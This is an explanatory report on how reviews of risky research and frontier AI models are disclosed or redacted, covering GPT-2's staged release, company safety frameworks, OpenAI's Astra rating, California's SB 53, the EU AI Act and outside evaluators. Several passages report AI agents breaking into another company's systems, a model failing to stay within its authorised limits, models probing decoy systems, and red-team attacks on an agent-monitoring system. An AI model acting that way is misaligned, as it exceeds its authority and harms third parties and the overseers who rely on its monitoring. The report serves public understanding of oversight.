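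Naming reviewers could expose them to harassment. Scientists who spoke publicly about COVID-19 received threats, and this research remains one of the most bitterly disputed subjects connected with the pandemic. Yet NIH already names the members of its own biosafety committees, and its minutes from September 2025 list their areas of expertise and mark those not affiliated with the agency (NIH, 2025). A review body can reduce the danger by publishing its membership without revealing who examined which project or how each person voted. Readers could then check expertise and conflicts of interest, though they could not hold any one reviewer responsible for a decision. Researchers have less protection, because a description of an unusual project may identify the laboratory without naming it.

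A committee that knows strangers will read its minutes may also record less in them. UTHealth's *IBC Minutes* (2025), from a medical university in Houston, record the chairperson reminding members that every protocol was confidential and that they must not discuss it with outsiders. The reminder is reasonable, but it shows that whoever writes the minutes has to both protect a confidential discussion and describe it publicly. NIH's proposed template should make required items harder to omit, but it cannot make members voice doubts they would rather keep off the record.

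The strongest reason for withholding anything is still the information hazard, which the July policy lists among the harms that can make research too dangerous to fund. The hazard applies to methods and results, and sometimes to a reviewer's reasons. If the new body said it rejected a project because a particular change would make a virus spread more easily, readers would learn which change to try. Publishing only annual totals and general categories of reasons avoids this but tells the public little about any single decision.

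Journals face the same difficulty once the experiment is complete. The bioethicist David Resnik argues that they, too, should be open about how they review dual-use papers. Under the July policy, authors are to describe their precautions if a journal asks, and editors "could consider" stricter review than usual. The policy does not require a journal that receives another paper like Fouchier's to consult anyone, or to tell readers whether it did.

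## What AI developers publish about their own reviews

An AI company usually tests its own model, decides whether to release it, and writes the public account of how it decided, whereas a journal editor who handles a virologist's paper has not done the experiment. In an early example, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and said that it would not release the full version.

### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

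OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in text, and the model could write several paragraphs on a topic a user gave it. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation, spam and online abuse. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and that some researchers could already reproduce the work.

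Anyone could experiment with the small version of GPT-2, but outsiders had to judge the full version from OpenAI's benchmark scores and sample texts. OpenAI said in a footnote that it had chosen the showcase samples by hand. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang complained that it had chosen the prompts too. One prompt asked for a news story about unicorns that speak English, and a nonsensical premise can make nonsense in the resulting text harder to notice. Zhang also believed at first that the unselected samples were much worse than the showcase ones. Alec Radford, one of GPT-2's creators, told him that he had linked to the wrong page, and Zhang published a correction, which was possible only because OpenAI had published unselected samples as well.

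Zhang mainly argued that a technology for deceiving people loses most of its power once they know about it, as happened with Photoshop. Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* that people rely on written language far more than on photographs. He worried that someone could use GPT-2 to fill a discussion with fake supporters of a cause. He expected copies to appear within months but thought even a short delay would give lawmakers some time to respond.

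Others suspected a publicity stunt. The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton called the technology unremarkable, according to IEEE Spectrum. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) cites his suggestion that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. While only OpenAI had the full model, nobody else could test it to settle the question.

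OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In May it also published about 250,000 sample texts for each version and setting, including versions it was still withholding, so that researchers could study bias and ways to detect machine-written text. It listed the factors behind its decision, such as how easily people could use each version and how soon others might copy it, but did not say how much weight it gave each factor or what finding would have led it to stop the releases.

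Four universities and institutes studied the larger GPT-2 models under agreements with OpenAI, which published their findings, including those that did not support release. In a Cornell survey, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI released the full model anyway because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but readers could use the published findings to dispute that decision.

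An outside partner who depends on a company for early access may hesitate to embarrass it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed that a neutral third party decide who gets access during a staged release.

It is hard to say whether the nine-month delay prevented any harm. OpenAI monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse but no sign that they had acted on it. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, attribute that discussion to the media attention that followed the February announcement. Declaring the model dangerous had interested some of the people OpenAI was worried about, although they showed little technical skill. The company also acknowledged that it could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals this way.

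Two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling replicated GPT-2 in August, according to the newsletter article *How to Share Dangerous AI*, and OpenAI knew of five other groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his replica but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable once OpenAI had described the model and released a smaller one.

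In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and other organisations, invited AI researchers to a dinner where they acted as the review panel of an imaginary company. In *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report a survey of 20 participants, who disagreed about whether openness, review before publication or sharing within trusted groups was best. But the participants agreed that if the field was going to restrict publication, it should have common rules instead of each organisation designing its own. One reason Whittlestone and Ovadya gave for wanting an accepted process was that a laboratory could otherwise cite misuse as an excuse for keeping its advances to itself.

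### From test results to a release decision

Twelve developers published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Each company designed its own rules, but by publishing them it at least told outsiders in advance what it would look for, which OpenAI had not done for GPT-2.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Some thresholds are fairly specific. For example, one threshold for AI that improves AI is a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

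According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, OpenAI's staff compile the test results in a Capabilities Report and the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, uses both reports to recommend what to do. Senior leadership makes the decision and can accept any remaining risk or act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

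For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each category, its reasons for deploying and any other information that was decisive. The list does not include the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. If the group advised against a release and the leadership overruled it, OpenAI could keep its promise by publishing the leadership's reasons without the group's advice.

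Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contain similar steps but different promises. The table shows what the three companies have promised to publish. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its policy shown here.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic (version 2.2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Public | Public | Public, but less precise than in version 2.0 |
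| Test results | Public for major deployments | Public in summary | No promise to publish |
| Recommendation and dissent | Not among the items it promises to publish | Internal feedback goes to the board and a separate trust | Framework does not name the reviewing body |
| Decision | Reasons public for major deployments | Goes to the board and the trust | No promise to publish a risk assessment |

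Under version 2.2, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. The trust in the table is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. An employee who disagreed with a release could therefore say so publicly even if the company did not disclose the disagreement.

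Google DeepMind named three internal councils in version 2.0 of its framework. In version 3.0 it replaced their names with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders know less about who reviews its models.

Some published rules are also hard for outsiders to apply. All three companies allow for considering how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released. The argument is that a careful company gains little by holding back a capability that anyone can get elsewhere. But to check such a decision, a reader also needs to know about the competitor's model and safeguards, and the competitor may have published very little.

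### Risk Reports and their redactions

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's promise to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* contrasts the long explanation Anthropic published for the change with unexplained revisions at Google DeepMind and xAI.

The new version of the policy relies heavily on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models and the protections in place. Anthropic publishes these reports with redactions. The policy sometimes requires an outside review, in which case the reviewers see a full or minimally redacted text.

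People outside a company can sometimes see more than the text it publishes, as happened with an earlier report on the risk that a model might sabotage its developer's work. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, internal documents that it had not written for the review, and answered METR's questions in writing and in conversation. Such documents are useful because they were not written to persuade an outside reader.

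An outside reviewer who has read the redacted passages can tell the public whether they would change the conclusion, without revealing what they say. Nobody could do this for readers of the Oppenheimer transcript in 1954, who had only asterisks marking the deletions and the Atomic Energy Commission's word about them. The reviewer's assurance is less reliable if the company chooses the reviewer or can control what the reviewer publishes, so its reliability depends on the terms that companies negotiate separately with each evaluator.

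### How SaferAI scored the promises

In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They derived the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One or two researchers scored each framework, two more checked for consistency, and the team published its reasoning for each score. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

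Scores for the transparency of evaluation results ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest because it promised summaries for the public and its staff, and information for its board and government bodies. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%, and Google DeepMind scored 43%. All twelve developers scored zero on one part of this measure, which was a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

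These figures measure what companies promised, and a company may do more or less than it promised. For example, xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model in 2025 without a model card, a short public document about a model's properties and tests. The researchers marked OpenAI down for not committing to alert anyone when a model reached the Critical level, but in 2026 OpenAI announced publicly that one had. The researchers also scored whether a commitment existed, not its quality, so a company could earn marks for promising to publish the results of a weak test.

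The scores also cover only version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, not its Risk Reports, and the researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework. Even so, because the reasoning is published, sceptical readers can look up the wording behind any score and disagree with it. Most of the companies don't make this possible for their own evaluations.

### Late and missing system cards

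A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The format varies, and some companies call it a model card. In 2025, developers released several major models before their system cards or without one. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety test results, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

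Both companies had told the Biden White House that they would publish reports for all significant new public models. The commitment may not have set a deadline, as some of Google's defenders argued, but a late report cannot help anyone decide whether to use the model in the meantime. Transformer points out that for those weeks, outsiders did not know whether Google had done any safety testing or whether the model had dangerous capabilities. Google had not even disclosed that a review had taken place, which is usually the safest information to release.

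Readers may be unable to check a card even when it is published on time. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who had studied OpenAI's biological tests for o1-preview, an earlier model. The tests used multiple-choice questions in place of practical work, and the analyst could not tell from the results whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk. He doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Publishing more of the same results would not help, because the weakness is in the tests. However, the analyst could find that weakness only because the tests had been published.

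Peter Wildeford, who co-founded a policy institute, told Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". One commenter replied that the call for transparency was becoming a mantra, and asked for practical ways to share results without also handing them to rivals and hostile states. That request is fair, but it hardly applies to the missing cards, because both companies had already published cards for other models and knew how to write one without giving away their methods.

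### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI was much more open about its Astra model in 2026. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI did not yet know the final rating, but said it was disclosing the finding to be transparent with the public and the security community.

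OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. It connected the Astra evidence with a separate July incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It also described work on monitoring and containment during training.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It said that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing it at every stage. No earlier OpenAI model had received the rating. OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, alongside its *Safety overview* (2026).

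The public also learned some of the evidence. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level* summarises the main figures:

- OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring.
- In tests with difficult tasks and tempting decoy systems, Astra kept to its assigned task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of comparable tests without production safeguards.
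- When testers tried to trick the models into helping with prohibited cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave Astra's most powerful cyber features only to a small group of testers. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

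These disclosures covered the threshold, the finding, some results and the decision, and security teams had almost four weeks' notice before the release. Outsiders could check only part of what was disclosed, because they can try to trick the released version of Astra but cannot repeat a test that needs a model without its production safeguards. The refusal figure implies that Astra failed to refuse about one in twelve prohibited requests, but it does not show how dangerous those requests were.

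Announcing the rating may have created a small information hazard, since it told rivals and attackers that a model could reach this level. OpenAI probably could not have avoided this, because it was about to release the model and defenders needed to know.

The public learned of the second decision, which concerned the safety of a more advanced model, from a newspaper. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported, and Reuters repeated, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Less than four weeks before the report, OpenAI had described in detail how it assessed the previous model.

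In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish its results and reasons when it makes a major deployment. A cancelled release is not a deployment, so OpenAI did not break the framework by leaving the news to the press. Developers also have legitimate reasons to keep quiet about an unfinished model. They may fix the fault within weeks, and a precise description of how the model exceeded its limits might help someone make another model do the same.

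A review that leads a developer to shelve a release may be the most informative kind for other developers. They would want to know which test revealed the problem and whether their own models behave the same way. OpenAI could describe the type of failure and the type of test without publishing the prompts. The case is also somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that the company's review can stop a product, not just add safeguards to it. If OpenAI had published its own account, outsiders could judge how strong that evidence is.

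A company also has a commercial reason to prefer the first kind of announcement. When OpenAI says that Astra has reached an unprecedented level of capability, it both warns the public and advertises its product. Lipton's suspicion of GPT-2 could apply here too, although a two-week training pause is an expensive way to generate publicity. Announcing a cancelled release has no such advantage. Two decisions are too few to establish that OpenAI publicises only the flattering ones, but a rule that covered decisions not to release would remove the temptation to do so.

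### Models used only inside the company

Developers increasingly use their most capable models, including ones they have not released, to write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next generation. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a misaligned or compromised model used this way could manipulate safety research or insert weaknesses into code. The new laws they examine touch on these risks but do not specify which facts about internal use a developer must disclose.

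They propose questions in four areas:

- Capabilities. How does the internal model differ from the public ones, and what share of the company's internal computing goes to it?
- Use. What tasks does it perform, and does it work without human direction for minutes, hours or days?
- Safeguards. Has the developer tested whether the model can consistently fool the systems that monitor it?
- Governance. Who may use it, which uses has the company prohibited, and what happens when the model behaves in a worrying way?

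They also ask what share of changes to the training process for frontier models is reviewed by a human expert. Outsiders could learn a good deal from that figure about how much a company trusts its models, and publishing it would reveal no technical method.

Developers have reasons to resist disclosure. A competitor could learn from computing figures that a new model is on the way, or speed up its own work in response. A description of the monitoring system could help an attacker evade it, and could also help the model, which may later come across the description. Reviewers of research on bombs and viruses never faced that last problem. Charnock and colleagues would address most of these concerns by publishing summaries, delaying the release of some facts, and giving sensitive details only to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. They suggest reporting benchmark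 scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

AI companies already disclose some internal uses of their models when it suits them. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. Anthropic has said that its staff used the Mythos model widely in the later stages of the model's own development. Neither company seems to have thought this information too sensitive to publish. A regular report would add less impressive facts, such as how often nobody checked the model's work.

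The proposal handles embarrassing findings less well. A company may not want the public to know that its models work for days with little supervision, and a summary cannot make that sound better without misleading people. The paper responds that developers benefit from finding worrying practices before they cause an incident. That is a good reason for a company to allow an outside review, but it doesn't give the company a reason to publish the findings.

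## Disclosure laws that allow redaction

Developers write the promises in their own safety frameworks and can change them, but California and the European Union (EU) now require developers by law to disclose some of what their reviews find. Both jurisdictions let developers remove sensitive passages from the public version. They differ most in who else can read the full text.

### What California makes developers publish

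California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

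The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests for them, uses outside evaluators, and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The company must follow its framework and review it every year. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification. Google DeepMind and xAI, which had revised their frameworks without explanation, would now have to justify any material change.

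A company must publish the transparency report on a model by the time it releases the model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information is enough. A company that published its test results weeks after a major release, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would probably now be breaking the law. But the duty begins only when a company makes a model available to others, so a company still doesn't have to report on a model whose release it cancels, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra.

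The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers only risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

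### Redactions, confidential reports and whistleblowers

SB 53 lets a developer redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. A reader might learn, for example, that a company cut a paragraph on test methods for cybersecurity reasons. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

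Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's public records law does not apply to these reports.

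The definition of an incident is narrow too. It mostly covers events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, though it also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not qualify.

The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Telling a newspaper is not protected. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person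 anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

Earlier drafts of the law were stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a version that required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. A later analysis by the California Legislature lists amendments that made the assessments of internal use confidential, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the new maximum is 0.2% of that revenue per violation.

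### The European design

The EU's AI Act places safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety chapter sets out what signatories must tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

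Signatories give the AI Office their unredacted safety framework within five business days of approving it. By the time a model goes on the market, they must also provide a Model Report, which contains:

- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which it would stop being true;
- an account of how the company decided to proceed;
- all test results relevant to the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
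- the safeguards and their limitations;
- available reports by outside evaluators, and a description of the access those evaluators had.

The random samples are a useful check because they prevent a company from picking only flattering examples, as OpenAI did with its showcase texts for GPT-2. The AI Office can ask for more. A company acting in good faith may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version with the main justification.

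The Model Report may contain redactions only if national security law requires them. This exception could affect American developers if US officials classify findings from reviews conducted under Executive Order 14409, the order behind the White House's unpublished framework.

The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to or safer than a reference model. The provision on summaries doesn't require them to mark what they remove or say why.

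Under *Article 78* of the EU AI Act, officials must keep what they receive confidential to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. *Recital 167*, a passage explaining the law's purpose, adds national security and the integrity of legal proceedings to the interests protected. In *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, Margoni and King (2026) describe the general design as sharing sensitive information confidentially with narrower audiences.

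The Code also gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, starting when they learn that their model was involved. They must report these incidents even if nobody was hurt. The Code is weaker than California's law on whistleblowers. It mentions not retaliating against people who report to the authorities only as an example of a healthy risk culture, although separate EU rules on whistleblowers still apply.

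### One finding under both laws

Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it gives serious help with cyberattacks. If the model only advises human hackers, SB 53 does not require the company to publish the finding. The law counts expert advice as a catastrophic risk when it concerns weapons of mass destruction, but counts a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The European rules cover "cyber offences" in general, as The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* notes, so the AI Office would hear about the model whether it advised hackers or acted on its own.

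Suppose the model can also run attacks by itself and could cause more than $1 billion in damage. The table shows who would read five sentences from the company's internal report if the company disclosed only what each system requires and removed whatever it could justify removing.

| Sentence in the internal report | California: public | California: officials | EU: public | EU: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
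| "The model broke into 7 of 20 protected test networks without human help." | In summary | The published summary | In general terms | In full |
| "It succeeded most often by attacking this login software in this way." | A note that the company cut a passage for security | The same note | Nothing | In full |
| "Our filter stops most prohibited requests but misses those split into small steps." | The filter, with a note in place of its weakness | The same text | The filter, without its weakness | In full |
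| "We consider the risk acceptable because only vetted customers will have access at first." | Perhaps the restriction, but not necessarily the reasoning | The same text | Perhaps the restriction | In full |
| "Two members of the safety team advised us to wait." | Nothing | Nothing, unless an employee reports it | Nothing | Perhaps, in the account of the decision |

California officials would learn little more than the public. If the company had also used the model internally, officials might receive a confidential summary of the risk from that use, but the summary would not have to describe the attack method or the weakness in the filter.

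An outside auditor who had tested the model would probably know the first three sentences from its own work. Neither SB 53 nor the Code's rules on Model Reports entitle the auditor to read the other two. SB 53 requires a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved, but it does not require an outside test. The Code requires a company that used no independent evaluator to justify this to the AI Office.

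Removing the second sentence is clearly right, since that sentence would immediately help an attacker. The third is harder to judge. Criminals could exploit the weakness, but customers deciding whether to rely on the filter would want to know about it. The company could say that the filter fails against some multi-step requests without explaining how to construct them. Either law would allow this, but neither would clearly require it.

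### What the Commission has disclosed

The AI Office gained its powers to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, and before that it depended on AI companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that a Commission spokesperson welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to one model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement on access.

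Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission confirmed the requests but did not at first name the recipients, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

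In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had attacked other organisations. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the public still could not tell whether the questions were simple requests or formal decisions. In November Virkkunen told four journalists at a meeting in Lisbon about a further round of questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved.

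The Commission has therefore disclosed the existence of its review, the subjects of its questions and, eventually, two of the companies' names. It has kept the questionnaires and replies confidential, which is reasonable while an inquiry is under way because the replies may describe weaknesses that other attackers could use. The delay in naming the two companies is harder to justify on security grounds, since both had already disclosed their incidents.

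Some of what the public knows comes from leaks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people, reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies may also dispute whether the AI Act applies. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that some lawyers argue the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. If those lawyers are right, the AI Office has less power to demand information about the kind of incident that most concerns it.

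### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law. Large developers will publish their safety frameworks and report incidents to the state within 72 hours, and a new state office will publish annual reports. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, the requirement that California dropped. An auditor with access to the full documents could check a company's redactions, but the public would benefit only if it could read the auditor's conclusions.

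The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to give information about advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme. This would mainly inform the government, not the public. A federal law could also reduce what Californians can read, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

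### Evidence on compliance so far

California has not yet had to report on how SB 53 is working. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on incidents, and the Attorney General must produce one on whistleblower complaints. Both reports will contain only anonymised totals. Neither office has to count redactions or assess whether they were necessary, so finding out how often companies redact will mean comparing the published documents one by one. Anthropic does redact its Risk Reports, but one company's practice is weak evidence of how others use the exemption.

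The European evidence is mixed. Commission officials said in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about incidents before the public knew. In November, according to ECO, Virkkunen said the companies had filed the required reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The requests to more than 30 companies about training data suggest that a duty to publish needs active enforcement, although they do not establish that any company broke the law.

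### Can anyone check a redaction?

Both systems let the company under review decide first what is too sensitive to publish, so it could hide an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies may obstruct other transparency duties in the AI Act by claiming secrecy for basic functions of their systems. Companies face the same temptation with safety reports, where the passage describing a safeguard's weakness is both the most useful to an attacker and the most damaging to the company's reputation.

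The usual reply is that a regulator with the full text can catch such abuse without exposing the secret. This is a good argument for the European system, where the AI Office can compare a public summary with the Model Report behind it. According to Mondaq, the office can also demand further documents and, if those are insufficient, evaluate a model itself. The Commission is building secure test environments for these evaluations, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

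The argument is much weaker for California. SB 53 requires a developer to keep the unredacted text but not to send it to anyone, and it gives the Office of Emergency Services no right to ask for it. The Attorney General could seek the text in a lawsuit, since a redaction that was unnecessary or made the report materially misleading would arguably make the published document unlawful. But the Attorney General would first need some reason to suspect a problem, most likely from an employee who has read the missing passage. The whistleblower protections are therefore essential to the redaction rules, but the legislature left out contractors, some of whom might notice an improper redaction.

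California's rule is better for readers because they can see that a company has redacted something and contest the stated reason. In Europe, readers may not know that anything is missing, and the officials who do know are bound by confidentiality. The AI Office could publicly vouch for the redactions, as an outside reviewer of a Risk Report can, but the Code does not require it to.

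## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators used to test most AI models over the internet, shortly before release. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some of them study internal systems too, often from the company's offices. Evaluators need the company's permission for this access, so the two sides negotiate what the evaluators may publish. The terms changed several times during the year and differed between the two companies, and between evaluators at the same company.

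METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on sabotage, did most of the early work. METR doesn't accept payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research* page, although developers have given it access and let it use their models for free.

### Assessments from February to August

In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. METR reports that the employee found several new vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues, writing for the research organisation GovAI, call this the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. They note that METR described one flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outside tester would probably have missed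 it. METR published its account on 26 March with sensitive information redacted.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might intentionally cause harm there. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March. The companies let METR test internal models, read the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked, and see non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents.

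METR wrote a private report for each company and published a joint one in May. Each company could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but "had no editorial control", according to METR. METR also said that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers could not check the redacted information themselves, but they knew that METR had seen it.

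The arrangement was less orderly when OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to Reuters, the investigators had planned two days at OpenAI but spent six there, over three visits. OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. The investigators also could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, according to Charnock and colleagues. The magazine Mother Jones reports that the three investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's.

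OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, which METR and Redwood published on 26 August. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They disclosed both kinds of change and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually provided. But they also said that their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting were influenced by a wider worry that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

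No contract could fully prevent outside evaluators from softening their reports. An evaluator who wants access next time has a reason to tone down a sentence even if the company has no right to change it. Readers can't notice this the way they can notice the gap left by a redaction, because they never see the more alarming draft.

OpenAI's control over the scope of the investigation may have mattered more than the redactions. In a letter to OpenAI dated 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that the company had dictated the terms and provided data on only one week of the agents' operation. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell the public whether the data the evaluators never received would have changed their conclusions.

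METR and Redwood also did a separate review that summer of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and they accepted stricter publication terms for it. The Singapore broadcaster CNA reports that each organisation sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that stayed in the building.

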